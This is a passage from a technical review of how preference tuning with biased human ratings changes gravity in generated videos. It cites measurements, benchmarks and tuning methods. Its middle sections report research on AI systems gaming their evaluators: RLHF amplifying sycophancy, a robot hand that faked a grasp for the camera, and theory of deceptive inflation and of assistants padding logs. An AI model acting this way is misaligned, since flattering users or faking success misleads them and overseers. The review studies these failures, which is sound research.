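The preference-tuning objective, average reward minus β times the KL from the original generator, has an exact solution. Write p for the original density of clips, q for the tuned one, and Z for the constant that makes p × exp(r/β) add up to one. The quantity to maximise then equals

β ln Z − β × KL(q, p × exp(r/β)/Z)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and KL is never negative, so the best choice makes it zero:

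new density = old density × exp(r/β) / Z

Some real generators make objects fall too slowly. Suppose this one does so badly, with a median gravity of 1.8, and that ln g follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of its clips then have gravity between 1.1 and 3.0. Multiplying this curve by exp(r/β) gives another normal curve, centred between the generator's starting point and the raters' favourite:

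ln(new median) = ln 1.8 + [2/(2 + β)] × (ln 14.5 − ln 1.8)

On a logarithmic scale, tuning moves the median 2/(2 + β) of the way from 1.8 to 14.5. The formula doesn't include real gravity, 9.81. The generator's median passes through that value only because it lies between 1.8 and 14.5.

| β | Median gravity (m/s²) | Time to fall 2 m at that gravity | Average score from raters | Average score against real gravity |
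|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1.8 | 1.49 s | −18.4 | −12.5 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.74 s | −2.3 | −0.70 |
| 0.46 | 9.8 | 0.64 s | −0.80 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.55 s | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Close to 0 | 14.5 | 0.53 s | 0 | −0.61 |

The last column uses the same scoring formula with 9.81 in place of 14.5. As β shrinks, the raters' scores keep rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have no reason to stop lowering β. But the score against real gravity peaks at a β of about 0.4 and then falls.

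Strong tuning also turns a modest preference into a near certainty. If the original generator was equally likely to produce a clip at 14.5 and one at 9.81, the tuned generator is exp(0.61/β) times as likely to produce the first as the second. That factor is 1.8 when β is 1 but about 450 when β is 0.1.

### When biased raters help and when they harm

Ratings with a shared error improved this generator considerably, and at a β of 1 they improved it more than unbiased ratings would have. Raters centred on 9.81 would have moved the median only to 5.6, because the penalty limits how far the generator moves. The biased raters' exaggeration partly offsets that limit. The advantage lasts until β drops to about 0.23.

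The outcome depends on where the generator starts:

- Below about 6.6, any amount of tuning brings the median closer to real gravity, because even 14.5 is nearer to it in proportion.
- Between 6.6 and 9.81, light tuning helps, but heavy tuning overshoots so far that the median ends up worse than it began.
- Between 9.81 and 14.5, any tuning makes the median worse.
- Above 14.5, any tuning helps.

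So the same raters can improve a poor generator and make a good one worse. If the median starts at 9.81 with the same spread, it rises to 12.7 at a β of 1 and to 14.2 at a β of 0.1. But tuning also makes the clips more alike, and with a spread this wide, the typical clip ends up closer to real gravity, off by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.65. The generators that clearly get worse are those that are already accurate and consistent. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, tuning at a β of 0.1 moves the median from 9.81 to 11.7 and nearly doubles the typical error, from about 11% to 21%.

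This matters more as generators improve, because ratings that help one version may harm the next. The effect also depends on the direction of the bias. Vicovaro and colleagues' participants preferred polystyrene spheres to fall at just under 6, when the right value is about 8.5. Raters like them would raise a generator's value from 1.8 but not as far as 8.5, and would slow down a generator that was already right.

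### What can weaken or divert the error

The reward model may reproduce only part of each drop in the raters' scores. If it reproduces a quarter, tuning at a β of 1 raises the median from 1.8 to 3.6 instead of 7.2. The error is weaker, but enough tuning still raises the median to 14.5.

Training also has to sample a clip before it can reward it. If the original clips have a standard deviation of 0.1, the median moves only from 1.8 to 2.1 at a β of 1. Even with the wider spread, roughly one clip in 3,000 falls at real gravity or faster. The exact solution multiplies the probability of those rare clips, but a real training run that samples a few hundred clips may never include one, so it has to increase the speed gradually by rewarding slightly faster falls.

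When raters tolerate a range of gravity values, their preferences about other features of a clip can still change the gravity a model generates. Suppose raters don't care about gravity within a certain range, and the generator starts with a median of 9.81 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of gravity. Suppose also that slower falls look sharper, which adds half a point to a clip's score each time its gravity halves. Tuning then lowers the median to 8.2 m/s² at a β of 1 and to 6.8 m/s² at a β of 0.5, although no rater prefers a slow fall. Both values lie within the range that people accepted for a wooden sphere.

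Something like this happens in image generators. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a model that began adding people that prompts hadn't asked for, because its reward model scored pictures with people higher. It also drifted toward an anime style when the prompt didn't call for realism. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models tuned on human-preference rewards often collapse toward a few styles and colours that the reward model scores highly.

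### From biased labels to changed behaviour in language models

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this argument for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. Its first theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Under that assumption, tuning makes any feature with bounded values more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the original model's outputs. In the falling example, the feature is gravity stronger than the real value, and its share of clips rises from about 0.03% to 15% at a β of 1 and to more than 99% at a β of 0.1.

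A further theorem relates the reward to the raters' choices, assuming unlimited data, a reward model that can give any output any score, and raters whose choices fit the same kind of rule as the reward model. The reward then favours agreement on average if and only if the raters' log-odds do, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Another version allows for raters who don't fit the rule, provided that their bias is large compared with the misfit.

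Because the theorem depends on the average log-odds, the reward can count against an error that raters prefer in most pairs. For example, raters might choose the too-fast fall 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the ball slams down very hard. The average log-odds would then be about −0.11, and the reward would count against fast falls overall. Raters' strong rejection of a few blatant errors can therefore outweigh their slight preference for many subtle ones, which gives the good-judge view some support.

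Shapira and colleagues also tested how reward affects a language model's behaviour. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, the average score was higher for agreeing. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers increased agreement with the false belief on the questions where agreeing had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. The test doesn't show how much of the higher reward for agreeing came from raters.

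### The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

In one early case, a mistake by human evaluators ended up in a trained system. OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) identifies the object as a ball.

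The evaluators all made the same error because they had the same flat view of the scene. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines so that people could judge depth. OpenAI concluded that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

This is good evidence that a shared visual error can pass through a reward model into behaviour. But the system being trained was a robot's policy rather than a video generator, and the evaluators misjudged depth rather than the laws of motion. The white lines fixed the error by giving evaluators missing information about where the hand was, which wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about how fast a ball should fall.

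*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of cases like the hand, in which an evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses between outcomes according to that belief. Training then maximises how good the results look instead of how good they are. The paper's main theorem compares the policy that looks best with the one that is best, in cases where neither is optimal by the other's standard. Compared with the best policy, the one that looks best must make people overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real value so that people underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. The hand is an example of deceptive inflation, and an assistant that fills its log with needless detail to prove that it did the work is an example of overjustification.

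The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that evaluators choose by the Bradley-Terry rule applied to their beliefs, and that the data and training are ideal. It doesn't require an intention to deceive.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work and defines evaluation error as the score that evaluators observe minus the true score. In the falling example, where the ideal fall scores zero on both scales, the error starts at −5.9 because the raters score a slow generator too low. At a β of 0.1, the error is +0.3, which means the raters now score the generator slightly too high.

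### Working back to what raters meant

Most raters who prefer the 14.5 clip presumably want a realistic fall, not stronger gravity, but are wrong about what a realistic fall looks like. If developers could separate that wish from the mistake, they could give raters the realistic fall they want.

Raters' choices alone don't separate what they want from the errors they make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann about a related problem, in which a computer watches a person act and tries to infer the person's goals. If the computer assumes nothing about how the person plans, every goal is compatible with every behaviour, even with unlimited data. For example, someone who does well at a task might be trying to succeed, or might be trying to fail and doing that badly.

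Shah and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that would get around this. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that the person either is close to optimal or has known goals in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid, each with a bias such as overconfidence. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used to imitate planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

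Wrong beliefs about motion are easier to account for than biases in general. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite research on impetus beliefs and suggest that people who perform a task badly may be acting sensibly by their own idea of physics. They infer that idea from people's actions in tasks with known goals, then use it to infer the same people's goals in new tasks. The method assumes that people act almost optimally by their own physics and that this physics stays the same. In simulation, it recovered goals that the standard method got wrong. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the inferred physics explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

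An imperfect model of people's errors can still be useful, within limits. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result that supports using such a model and another that shows the limits. Both assume that knowing exactly how the person acts would be enough to identify one true reward.

In tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever, the inferred reward can be badly wrong for some hypothetical person, however closely the assumed model matches that person's real behaviour. The proof constructs this person by changing behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

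The good news needs an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the value of an option rises, a person who already prefers it never switches away. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL between real and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the model of the person therefore halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander. The players didn't properly allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, and the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to how they really played.

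These studies infer goals from actions, whereas raters only choose between clips. Lang and Forré cover ratings more directly and allow evaluators to be wrong about something they see in full. In their model, a person values certain features of an event and scores the event by how strongly each feature seems to be present. A rater who chose the 14.5 clip values realistic falling, sees the whole fall, and believes it is realistic. A developer who knew this could attribute the choice to the rater's preference for realistic falling and then supply the correct value, 9.81.

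To recover the person's values in full, the developer must know the person's beliefs exactly, and those beliefs must vary enough across clips to separate the features. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of these beliefs can sometimes replace the exact one. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing for later.

Ratings don't always contain enough information to identify an evaluator's values. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator's choices may fit several different sets of values, even when developers know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly and have unlimited choice data. The proof assumes that people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule. When only one set of values fits, a small enough mistake about the beliefs leads to a small error in the inferred values.

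### Over-optimization of the reward model

A reward model can also introduce errors into a generator when the raters are right, because it learns from limited data and has errors of its own. Past a certain point in tuning, the generator's score keeps rising while the quality of its videos falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

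R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits methods like direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 judging the answers. In *CoRe* (2026), a small version of the video generator Wan2.1 collapsed when trained with a fixed reward model, but not when the reward model changed along with the generator.

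Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If K is the allowed KL and M the number of comparisons, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further tuning gains nothing and risks over-optimization. More labels help very slowly, because doubling the gain requires about quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, for example by going from 100 comparisons to 100 million. The proof assumes that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and that nobody uses those values to choose which pairs to compare. For noisy labels, it also assumes that the errors are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

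In an experiment with language models, Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the same pattern held, although the fit was slightly looser. The share of changed labels is close to the 35% error rate of the unbiased raters in the falling example, so the result supports the claim that a reward model can tolerate a lot of random error.

Neither that result nor Gao and colleagues' results bear on shared error, because both experiments treat the gold model as the truth. If people's preferences are wrong, a gold model that copied them perfectly would be wrong too. In the falling example, the reward model copies the raters' preferences without error, yet the score against real gravity still rises and then drops. A developer can't tell from the ratings when this happens, so they have to measure how objects fall in the videos.

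## Whether trained models show their raters' errors

Researchers have measured how fast objects fall in generated videos and found that they fall much too slowly. Raters who share a preference for slow motion could have caused this, but so could several things unrelated to raters. The best evidence would come from measuring gravity in one generator's videos before and after tuning it on raters' choices, but no known study has done this. Two projects that trained generators on human labels come closest.

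### Balls that fall as if on the Moon

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, tested six generators: Google's Veo 3, HunyuanVideo, and two sizes each of Wan and Cosmos-Predict2. They used a 3D graphics program to render 75 scenes in which a sports ball hangs between half a metre and four metres above the ground. Each generator received the first frame and a prompt describing a natural fall without air resistance. It then made four versions of each clip, most of them two seconds long. A tracking program found the time of impact, t, and the researchers calculated effective gravity from the known height, h:

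g = 2h/t²

The table also gives the time a two-metre fall would take at each median, and results from a second test with two balls. In that test, a positive lag means the upper ball fell more slowly than the lower one. The last two rows show Wan after extra training on correct falls.

| Generator | Median gravity (m/s²) | Mean gravity (m/s²) | Time to fall 2 m at the median | Mean lag of the upper ball (frames) |
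|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.08 | 2.27 | 1.39 s | 6.71 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.30 | 1.85 | 1.75 s | −2.77 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.01 | 1.51 | 1.99 s | 4.03 |
| HunyuanVideo | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.87 s | Not reported |
| Wan 5B | 1.24 | 1.81 | 1.80 s | −4.22 |
| Wan 14B | 1.19 | 2.18 | 1.83 s | 2.22 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.38 | 6.43 | 0.79 s | −0.95 |
| Wan 14B with adapter | 5.63 | 5.51 | 0.84 s | 0.14 |

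The real values are 9.81 metres per second squared and 0.64 seconds. The six standard models averaged between 1.51 and 2.27 metres per second squared; for comparison, gravity on the Moon is about 1.6. The paper's introduction gives the range as 0.38 to 2.27, but its detailed results attribute the 0.38 to a separate model that makes the ball follow a given path.

More detailed prompts didn't help. When the researchers stated the ball's size, its height, the camera's position and the strength of gravity, Wan 5B's average rose slightly to 2.06, while Veo 3's fell to 1.63 and Cosmos 2B's to 1.25.

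A generator has no absolute measure of length or time, so its falls might be correct for a different scale or frame rate. A fall with an effective gravity of 1.24 m/s² would be correct if everything in the scene were eight times as large, but then a basketball would be almost two metres across. An error in playback speed is more plausible. If a generator ran everything at 40% of normal speed, playing its clips two and a half times as fast would correct them all.

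Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried this by using 30 of the scenes to calculate one speed correction for each generator, then applying it to the other 45. This moved the average to between 9.4 and 13.9, but individual clips still varied widely. For Veo 3, the middle half of the clips ranged from 4.2 to 13.7.

They then calculated a separate correction for each scene from two of its four clips and tested it on the other two. They conclude that this didn't help substantially either, but Veo 3's results suggest otherwise. Its median became 9.77, and the middle half of its clips fell between 8.6 and 11.1. Veo 3 therefore seems to slow each scene by a fairly consistent amount, which differs between scenes. Wan 5B did much worse, with a median of 17.0. The correction requires the correct fall time in advance, so it can't repair a clip whose physics is unknown.

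### Two balls in one clip

The two-ball test avoids the problem of scale and frame rate. Two identical balls start to fall at the same moment from heights h₁ and h₂, at the same distance from the camera. Each height equals half of gravity times the square of that ball's fall time, so

h₁ = ½gt₁² and h₂ = ½gt₂²

Dividing one equation by the other gives

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

Gravity cancels because it is the same for both balls. If the scene is twice as large as it looks, both heights double and their ratio stays the same. If the frame rate is wrong, both times change by the same factor, so their ratio also stays the same. A ball that falls four metres should therefore take twice as long as one that falls one metre, on Earth or on the Moon.

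The generators often broke this rule in 50 such scenes. The researchers timed the lower ball's fall to the ground, then timed the upper ball over the same distance. In Veo 3's clips, the upper ball took on average 6.7 frames longer, or about 0.28 seconds. In clips from Wan 5B and Cosmos 2B, the upper ball was faster on average. Some individual clips had much larger errors in both directions. In Wan 5B's clips, the upper ball took between 35 frames fewer and 30 frames more than the lower ball.

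A generator with consistent lunar gravity would pass the two-ball test, so the test detects inconsistent gravity rather than slow falls. If raters had trained a generator to show weak gravity, both balls should fall slowly but at the same rate. The different rates therefore need an explanation other than shared error, though raters may have accepted them.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, found a different inconsistency when they gave three open generators simple drawn scenes and asked for different strengths of gravity. In one generator, CogVideoX, gravity depended mainly on the seed, the number that determines the random noise a clip starts from. The object accelerated downward at about 11.4 metres per second squared with one seed and about 7.1 with another, whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15. These figures cover only clips in which the object moved smoothly enough to track.

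One of those values is above real gravity and the other is below it, so objects in the generated videos don't always fall too slowly. The result also counts against the idea that raters have pulled CogVideoX toward a single value they prefer. Strong tuning of that kind should make the values from different seeds more similar, though light tuning could leave them far apart.

### A correction from 100 clips

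Thozhiyoor and colleagues next trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original network, for Wan 5B. They trained it on 100 rendered clips of a single ball falling correctly, which took about six hours on two graphics processors. Average gravity in the generated clips rose from 1.81 to 6.43, about 65% of the real value. The middle half of the values ranged from 3.95 to 8.65, so many falls were still clearly wrong.

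The adapter also improved scenes unlike those it was trained on. The two balls fell at more similar rates, with lags between −8 and 4 frames, and cubes slid down slopes more realistically. On 361 real videos of falling objects, the generator's predicted paths came closer to the real ones.

Wan's design doesn't force it to produce lunar gravity, since the same network can make much faster falls after a little training on the right examples. But the adapter would work whether the original error came from slow-motion footage or from raters, because new training can override either.

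### Comparing the error with raters' preferences

If raters' preferences had produced these falls, the laboratory studies should point to a similar value for gravity. They disagree even on whether gravity looks right when it is stronger or weaker than in reality. The median choice for bouncing balls was 14.5 metres per second squared, but a small disk's motion looked more like a physical bounce at a sixteenth of real gravity than at full strength. Only the disk study gives any support to gravity as weak as the generators'. At life size, the average participant found even polystyrene too slow below 3.7 metres per second squared, and all six generators' medians are well below that.

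Most of the preferences found in the laboratory would therefore lead raters to push these generators toward faster falls. The slow falls could still remain after tuning if the tuning was light or if raters mostly judged clips on other features. Raters of small clips might also misjudge scale, as people may have done with the disk. But the measured falls don't appear to match a known human preference.

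### Which of the tested models learned from raters

The developers' reports answer this only in part. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on that family, describes a final training stage on selected high-quality images and videos, with the same training objective as before. It doesn't describe tuning on choices between clips. People still influenced the training data. They scored samples from 1 to 5 for visual quality, and a program trained on those scores then rated the whole collection. If this account is complete, slow falls can arise without preference tuning. The evidence for Wan 5B is indirect because that model belongs to Wan2.2, a later release than the report covers.

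NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Predict2* page presents the tested models as simulators for robots and other physical AI. NVIDIA used a reward model trained on human choices to tune their successor, Cosmos-Predict2.5, but that doesn't mean it did the same with the earlier version. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* reports that raters preferred Veo 3's clips to those of rival generators, but Google could have run this test on finished clips without training on raters' choices.

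The gravity study therefore can't be used to compare tuned and untuned generators. Even if each model's full training history were known, the comparison would be weak because the models also differ in data, size and design.

### Other reasons for slow falls

Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest four causes, none of which they test. The training data may contain a lot of slow-motion footage. Generators may lose fine detail about timing when they compress video. Training, including training on human feedback, may reward attractive pictures more than correct motion. A generator may also learn that a ball in the air ends up on the ground without learning the exact motion in between.

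Slow-motion footage could easily produce an error of this size. If a camera records 60 frames per second and the clip plays back at 24, the clip lasts two and a half times as long as the real event, and its effective gravity is 0.16 times the real value, or about 1.6 metres per second squared. At 120 recorded frames per second, effective gravity drops to about 0.4 metres per second squared. Wan's developers sorted their training videos into six classes by quality of movement, favouring clean, smooth motion and removing shaky footage. None of the classes is for slow motion, so a sharp slow-motion shot could have passed as a good example. But nobody has shown how many such shots the training data contained, or retrained a generator without them.

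Compression may also contribute. Wan's encoder turns every four frames into one step, and a real two-metre fall lasts only about 15 frames at 24 frames per second, so the generator must represent the whole fall in about four steps. The adapter leaves this compression unchanged and still makes falls much faster, so compression can't explain most of the error.

The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that generators spread an event over most of the clip. The standard clips lasted two seconds. If a ball dropped from 2.25 metres, the middle of the tested heights, takes 1.9 seconds to land, its effective gravity is 1.25, which is close to the medians for most of the models. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested a version of Wan that makes five-second clips from a first and a last frame. Its median gravity was 0.22, equivalent to a fall of about 4.5 seconds from the same height. The researchers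 suspect that five-second clips default to slow motion.

If the generators stretch falls to fill the clip, objects should fall faster in shorter clips. But when the researchers asked Wan for one-second clips, the ball sometimes stayed in the air or an extra object appeared. A proper test would need to compare the same scenes at several clip lengths.

### From 67,000 labels to a tuned generator

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, followed the whole path from human labels to a tuned generator. They had 65 people judge videos from 14 generators in scenes such as driving, robotics and human activities. The voters cast 8,336 votes, each containing eight labels, for a total of about 67,000. One label scored how well the clip followed its instructions, two covered general quality, and five covered physics:

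- whether objects moved without any force
- whether solid objects deformed or changed size
- whether liquids flowed unnaturally
- whether objects passed through each other
- whether anything violated gravity, for example by floating

The researchers trained an automated judge on the labels, then used it as a reward model for the video generator Open-Sora 1.2. For yes/no questions about violations, the reward was the judge's probability of answering "no" minus its probability of answering "yes". Because the judge is a neural network, the training program could calculate how a small change in the clip would change this reward, and adjust the generator to increase it.

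Li, Fang and colleagues report that tuning improved the generator and show examples with less flicker, less deformation and more natural waves. They give no scores for the tuned model and don't measure how fast anything falls in its clips. The examples support the good-judge view for visible faults, but they may not be typical.

The labels also provided little training signal for correcting the generator's gravity. Voters found gravity violations in only 8% of the original Open-Sora clips, and the judge found them in about 3%. A ball that falls at lunar gravity probably wouldn't be marked as a violation, because it doesn't float. Voters found deformed or resized objects in 68% of the clips, so the generator had far more room to improve on those errors.

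### When cleaner clips have less movement

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that raters' choices can change a generator's motion. The researchers used a text-to-video generator to make two clips for each of 30,000 prompts. Annotators chose the better clip or marked a tie, considering fit to the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time. About 10,000 pairs had a winner, and the researchers used these to train the generator with direct preference optimization.

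Tuning improved image quality but reduced movement. On a set of 419 prompts about human actions, the generator's score for amount of movement fell from 83.69 to 72.55, while its image quality score rose from 56.26 to 61.20. Movement also fell after tuning when measured with an automated reward model. Wu and colleagues point to the same problem in two earlier projects that used other generators.

They attribute the calmer output to the way the pairs were made. When two clips start from unrelated noise, one may be almost still and the other full of action. The more active clip usually contains more visible faults, such as bent limbs or flicker, so annotators tend to choose the calmer one. Direct preference optimization then trains the generator to make calm clips.

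To test this, the researchers made pairs of clips with nearly the same movement. They added some noise to a real video and had the generator remove it in two separate runs. The two results kept the original motion but differed in detail, so annotators could choose the cleaner one without also choosing less movement. In the final method, DenseDPO, annotators compared the clips one second at a time.

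| Training | Movement, 419 action prompts | Movement, 128 varied prompts | Image quality, 419 action prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 83.69 | 84.16 | 56.26 |
| Choices between unrelated clips | 72.55 | 80.25 | 61.20 |
| Choices between clips with matched motion | 79.95 | 84.69 | 59.84 |
| Choices for each second, matched motion | 84.73 | 85.38 | 61.52 |

Matching the motion recovered most or all of the lost movement, which is good evidence that the original pairs caused the loss. The annotators preferred cleaner pictures, which tended to show calmer scenes, so the generator learned to produce less movement. This could happen without the annotators having a false belief about physics, which supports the weak-signal view's claim that ratings can change motion by accident.

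The result doesn't establish that falls became slower. Slower falls would lower the movement score, but so would people in the clip doing less or the camera staying still, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure gravity.

DenseDPO also tested the effect of random error by reversing some of its labels. On the 128 varied prompts, reversing 40% of them reduced the image quality score from 60.92 to 55.42, but the movement score fell only from 85.38 to 84.27. The one-sided choices between unrelated clips had lowered the movement score to 80.25 on the same prompts. A consistent preference for calm clips changed how things moved in the generated videos, while random errors mostly made the training less effective.

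### Physics scores before and after tuning

Other studies report physics scores for preference-tuned generators, but they don't isolate the effect of raters. *PhyGDPO* (2025) compares several preference-tuning methods on a small version of Wan and finds large gains with its own method, especially for difficult actions. Its physics scores come from automated judges, so a video in which an object falls too slowly could still score well if the judges don't detect the error.

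The Physics-IQ benchmark comes closer to a physical measurement. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in a gap between them. Generators continue each scene, and a program compares where and when things move with what really happened. A score of 100% means that the generated video matches the real one as closely as two real recordings of the same event match each other. The best of the older models they tested scored 29.5%, and scores had no relation to how realistic the videos looked. A developer who tunes for realism therefore can't assume that the physics will improve too.

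*RDPO* used this benchmark to test the generator LTX-2B before and after preference tuning. LTX-2B scored 24.40 at first and improved after the developers tuned it on pairs built from real footage. Preference tuning can therefore improve a model's physics when the labels contain information about physics, but no rater chose the preferred video in each pair.

### An experiment that could settle it

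A direct test would tune two copies of one generator on the same pairs of clips and change only the labels. Researchers could render each pair so that the two clips differ only in gravity. Raters would label the pairs for the first copy by choosing the fall that looks more natural, while a program would label them for the second by choosing the clip with gravity closer to 9.81 m/s². Both copies would get the same amount of training and the same penalty for diverging from the original generator.

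The starting generator should already make objects fall at close to the right speed, because even biased raters can improve one whose objects fall much too slowly. Extra training on correct clips, as with the Wan adapter, could produce such a generator. The pairs should include equal numbers of falls that are too fast and too slow, so that the program's labels don't simply favour faster falls.

Two more copies of the model would help interpret the result. One would be trained on random labels, to show any change caused by training on the rendered clips alone. The other would be trained on the program's labels, with enough of them reversed at random to match the raters' inconsistency. If the copy trained on the raters' labels did worse than this one, random error alone couldn't explain the difference.

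The researchers would then measure falls from new heights. They would use the same seeds for every copy, because the seed can change gravity a lot. They should include both heavy and light balls, because people in the laboratory preferred to see polystyrene fall at just under 6, when the correct value is about 8.5.

| View | Ordinary ball after tuning on raters' choices | Polystyrene ball | Effect of more ratings |
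|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Moves from 9.81 toward the raters' preferred value | Falls well below 8.5 | The error remains |
| Good judge | Stays close to 9.81 | Stays close to 8.5 | Remaining errors shrink |
| Weak signal | Changes no more than the copy with random labels | The same | Little change |

On all three views, the copy trained on the program's labels should stay close to the correct values and become more consistent. If it doesn't, the training method can't teach gravity from such pairs, and we can't learn anything about human judgment from the copy trained on the raters' labels.

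Researchers could run a second round in which the slower clip in each pair is slightly sharper. If the copy of the model trained on the raters' choices was accurate in the first round but generated slower motion in the second, the raters would have known the right speed but chosen the sharper clip anyway. Developers could then fix the problem by matching picture quality within pairs, as Wu and colleagues matched motion, without correcting raters' beliefs about gravity.

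## Rewards computed from measured or simulated motion

Some developers already tune generators using scores computed by software instead of raters' judgments of which motion looks right. The software measures the motion in a clip, then scores it with a formula or by comparison with a reference. Raters' beliefs about falling can't directly affect such a score, but the score can be wrong for other reasons, and training can exploit its weaknesses.

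### A penalty for uneven acceleration

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *What about gravity in video generation?* that neither people nor automated judges can evaluate precisely how well a clip obeys physical laws, unless the violation is blatant. Their method, NewtonRewards, replaces these judgments with a calculation. In their survey, Li and colleagues treat NewtonRewards as the main example of a physics reward based on verifiable measurements.

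Le and colleagues first trained the generator Open-Sora 1.2 on 50,000 simulated clips. These showed five motions in equal numbers: a drop, a horizontal throw, an angled throw, and slides down and up a ramp. In the reward stage, a program estimated the optical flow of each generated clip, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If φₜ is the movement between frame t and the next frame, the residual is

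φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁

The penalty is the square of this residual. The table covers four 0.1-second steps after a ball is released from rest, under Earth's gravity and under roughly lunar gravity.

| Gravity (m/s²) | Fall in step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Residual, steps 1–3 | Residual, steps 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.81 | 4.9 cm | 14.7 cm | 24.5 cm | 34.3 cm | 24.5 − 29.4 + 4.9 = 0 | 34.3 − 49.0 + 14.7 = 0 |
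| 1.6 | 0.8 cm | 2.4 cm | 4.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 4.0 − 4.8 + 0.8 = 0 | 5.6 − 8.0 + 2.4 = 0 |

This works for any constant acceleration g. If each step lasts s seconds, the ball falls ½gs²(2n − 1) in step n, and the residual is

½gs² × [(2n + 1) − 2(2n − 1) + (2n − 3)] = 0

The bracketed term is zero for any value of g, so the residual is the same under Earth's gravity and lunar gravity. It is also zero for a ball that falls at constant speed, an error that many viewers in the laboratory accepted.

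Slow motion lowers the penalty for falls that aren't perfectly smooth. Halving every movement in a jerky clip cuts the squared residual to a quarter. A correct landing also raises the penalty, because the object's acceleration changes abruptly when it hits the ground. For a ball dropped from 1.5 metres, this happens after about 0.55 seconds, and it adds to the penalty unless developers leave those frames out.

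When Le and colleagues trained on the residual alone, objects disappeared or barely moved, and the average speed in the picture fell by two-thirds. A missing object has no residual. They therefore added a second term, which they call mass conservation. A video network called V-JEPA 2 turns each frame into numbers that describe its content, and the term penalizes differences between these numbers and those for a simulated clip. If an object vanishes, the numbers change. The term doesn't measure mass, so two balls that look the same would get the same numbers even if one were much heavier.

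### What sets the strength of gravity

The simulated clips use gravity of 9.81 m/s², so a ball that falls too slowly is in the wrong place in most frames, and the second term could in principle correct this. In practice the term seems to do little: when Le and colleagues used it without the residual, the generator's errors in velocity and acceleration were very slightly larger than before the reward stage.

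The generator more likely learned the strength of gravity from the 50,000 simulated clips. It also receives the first four frames of each scene as input. At 16 frames per second, a ball released in the first frame has fallen about 17 centimetres by the fourth, so these frames show how fast it is accelerating.

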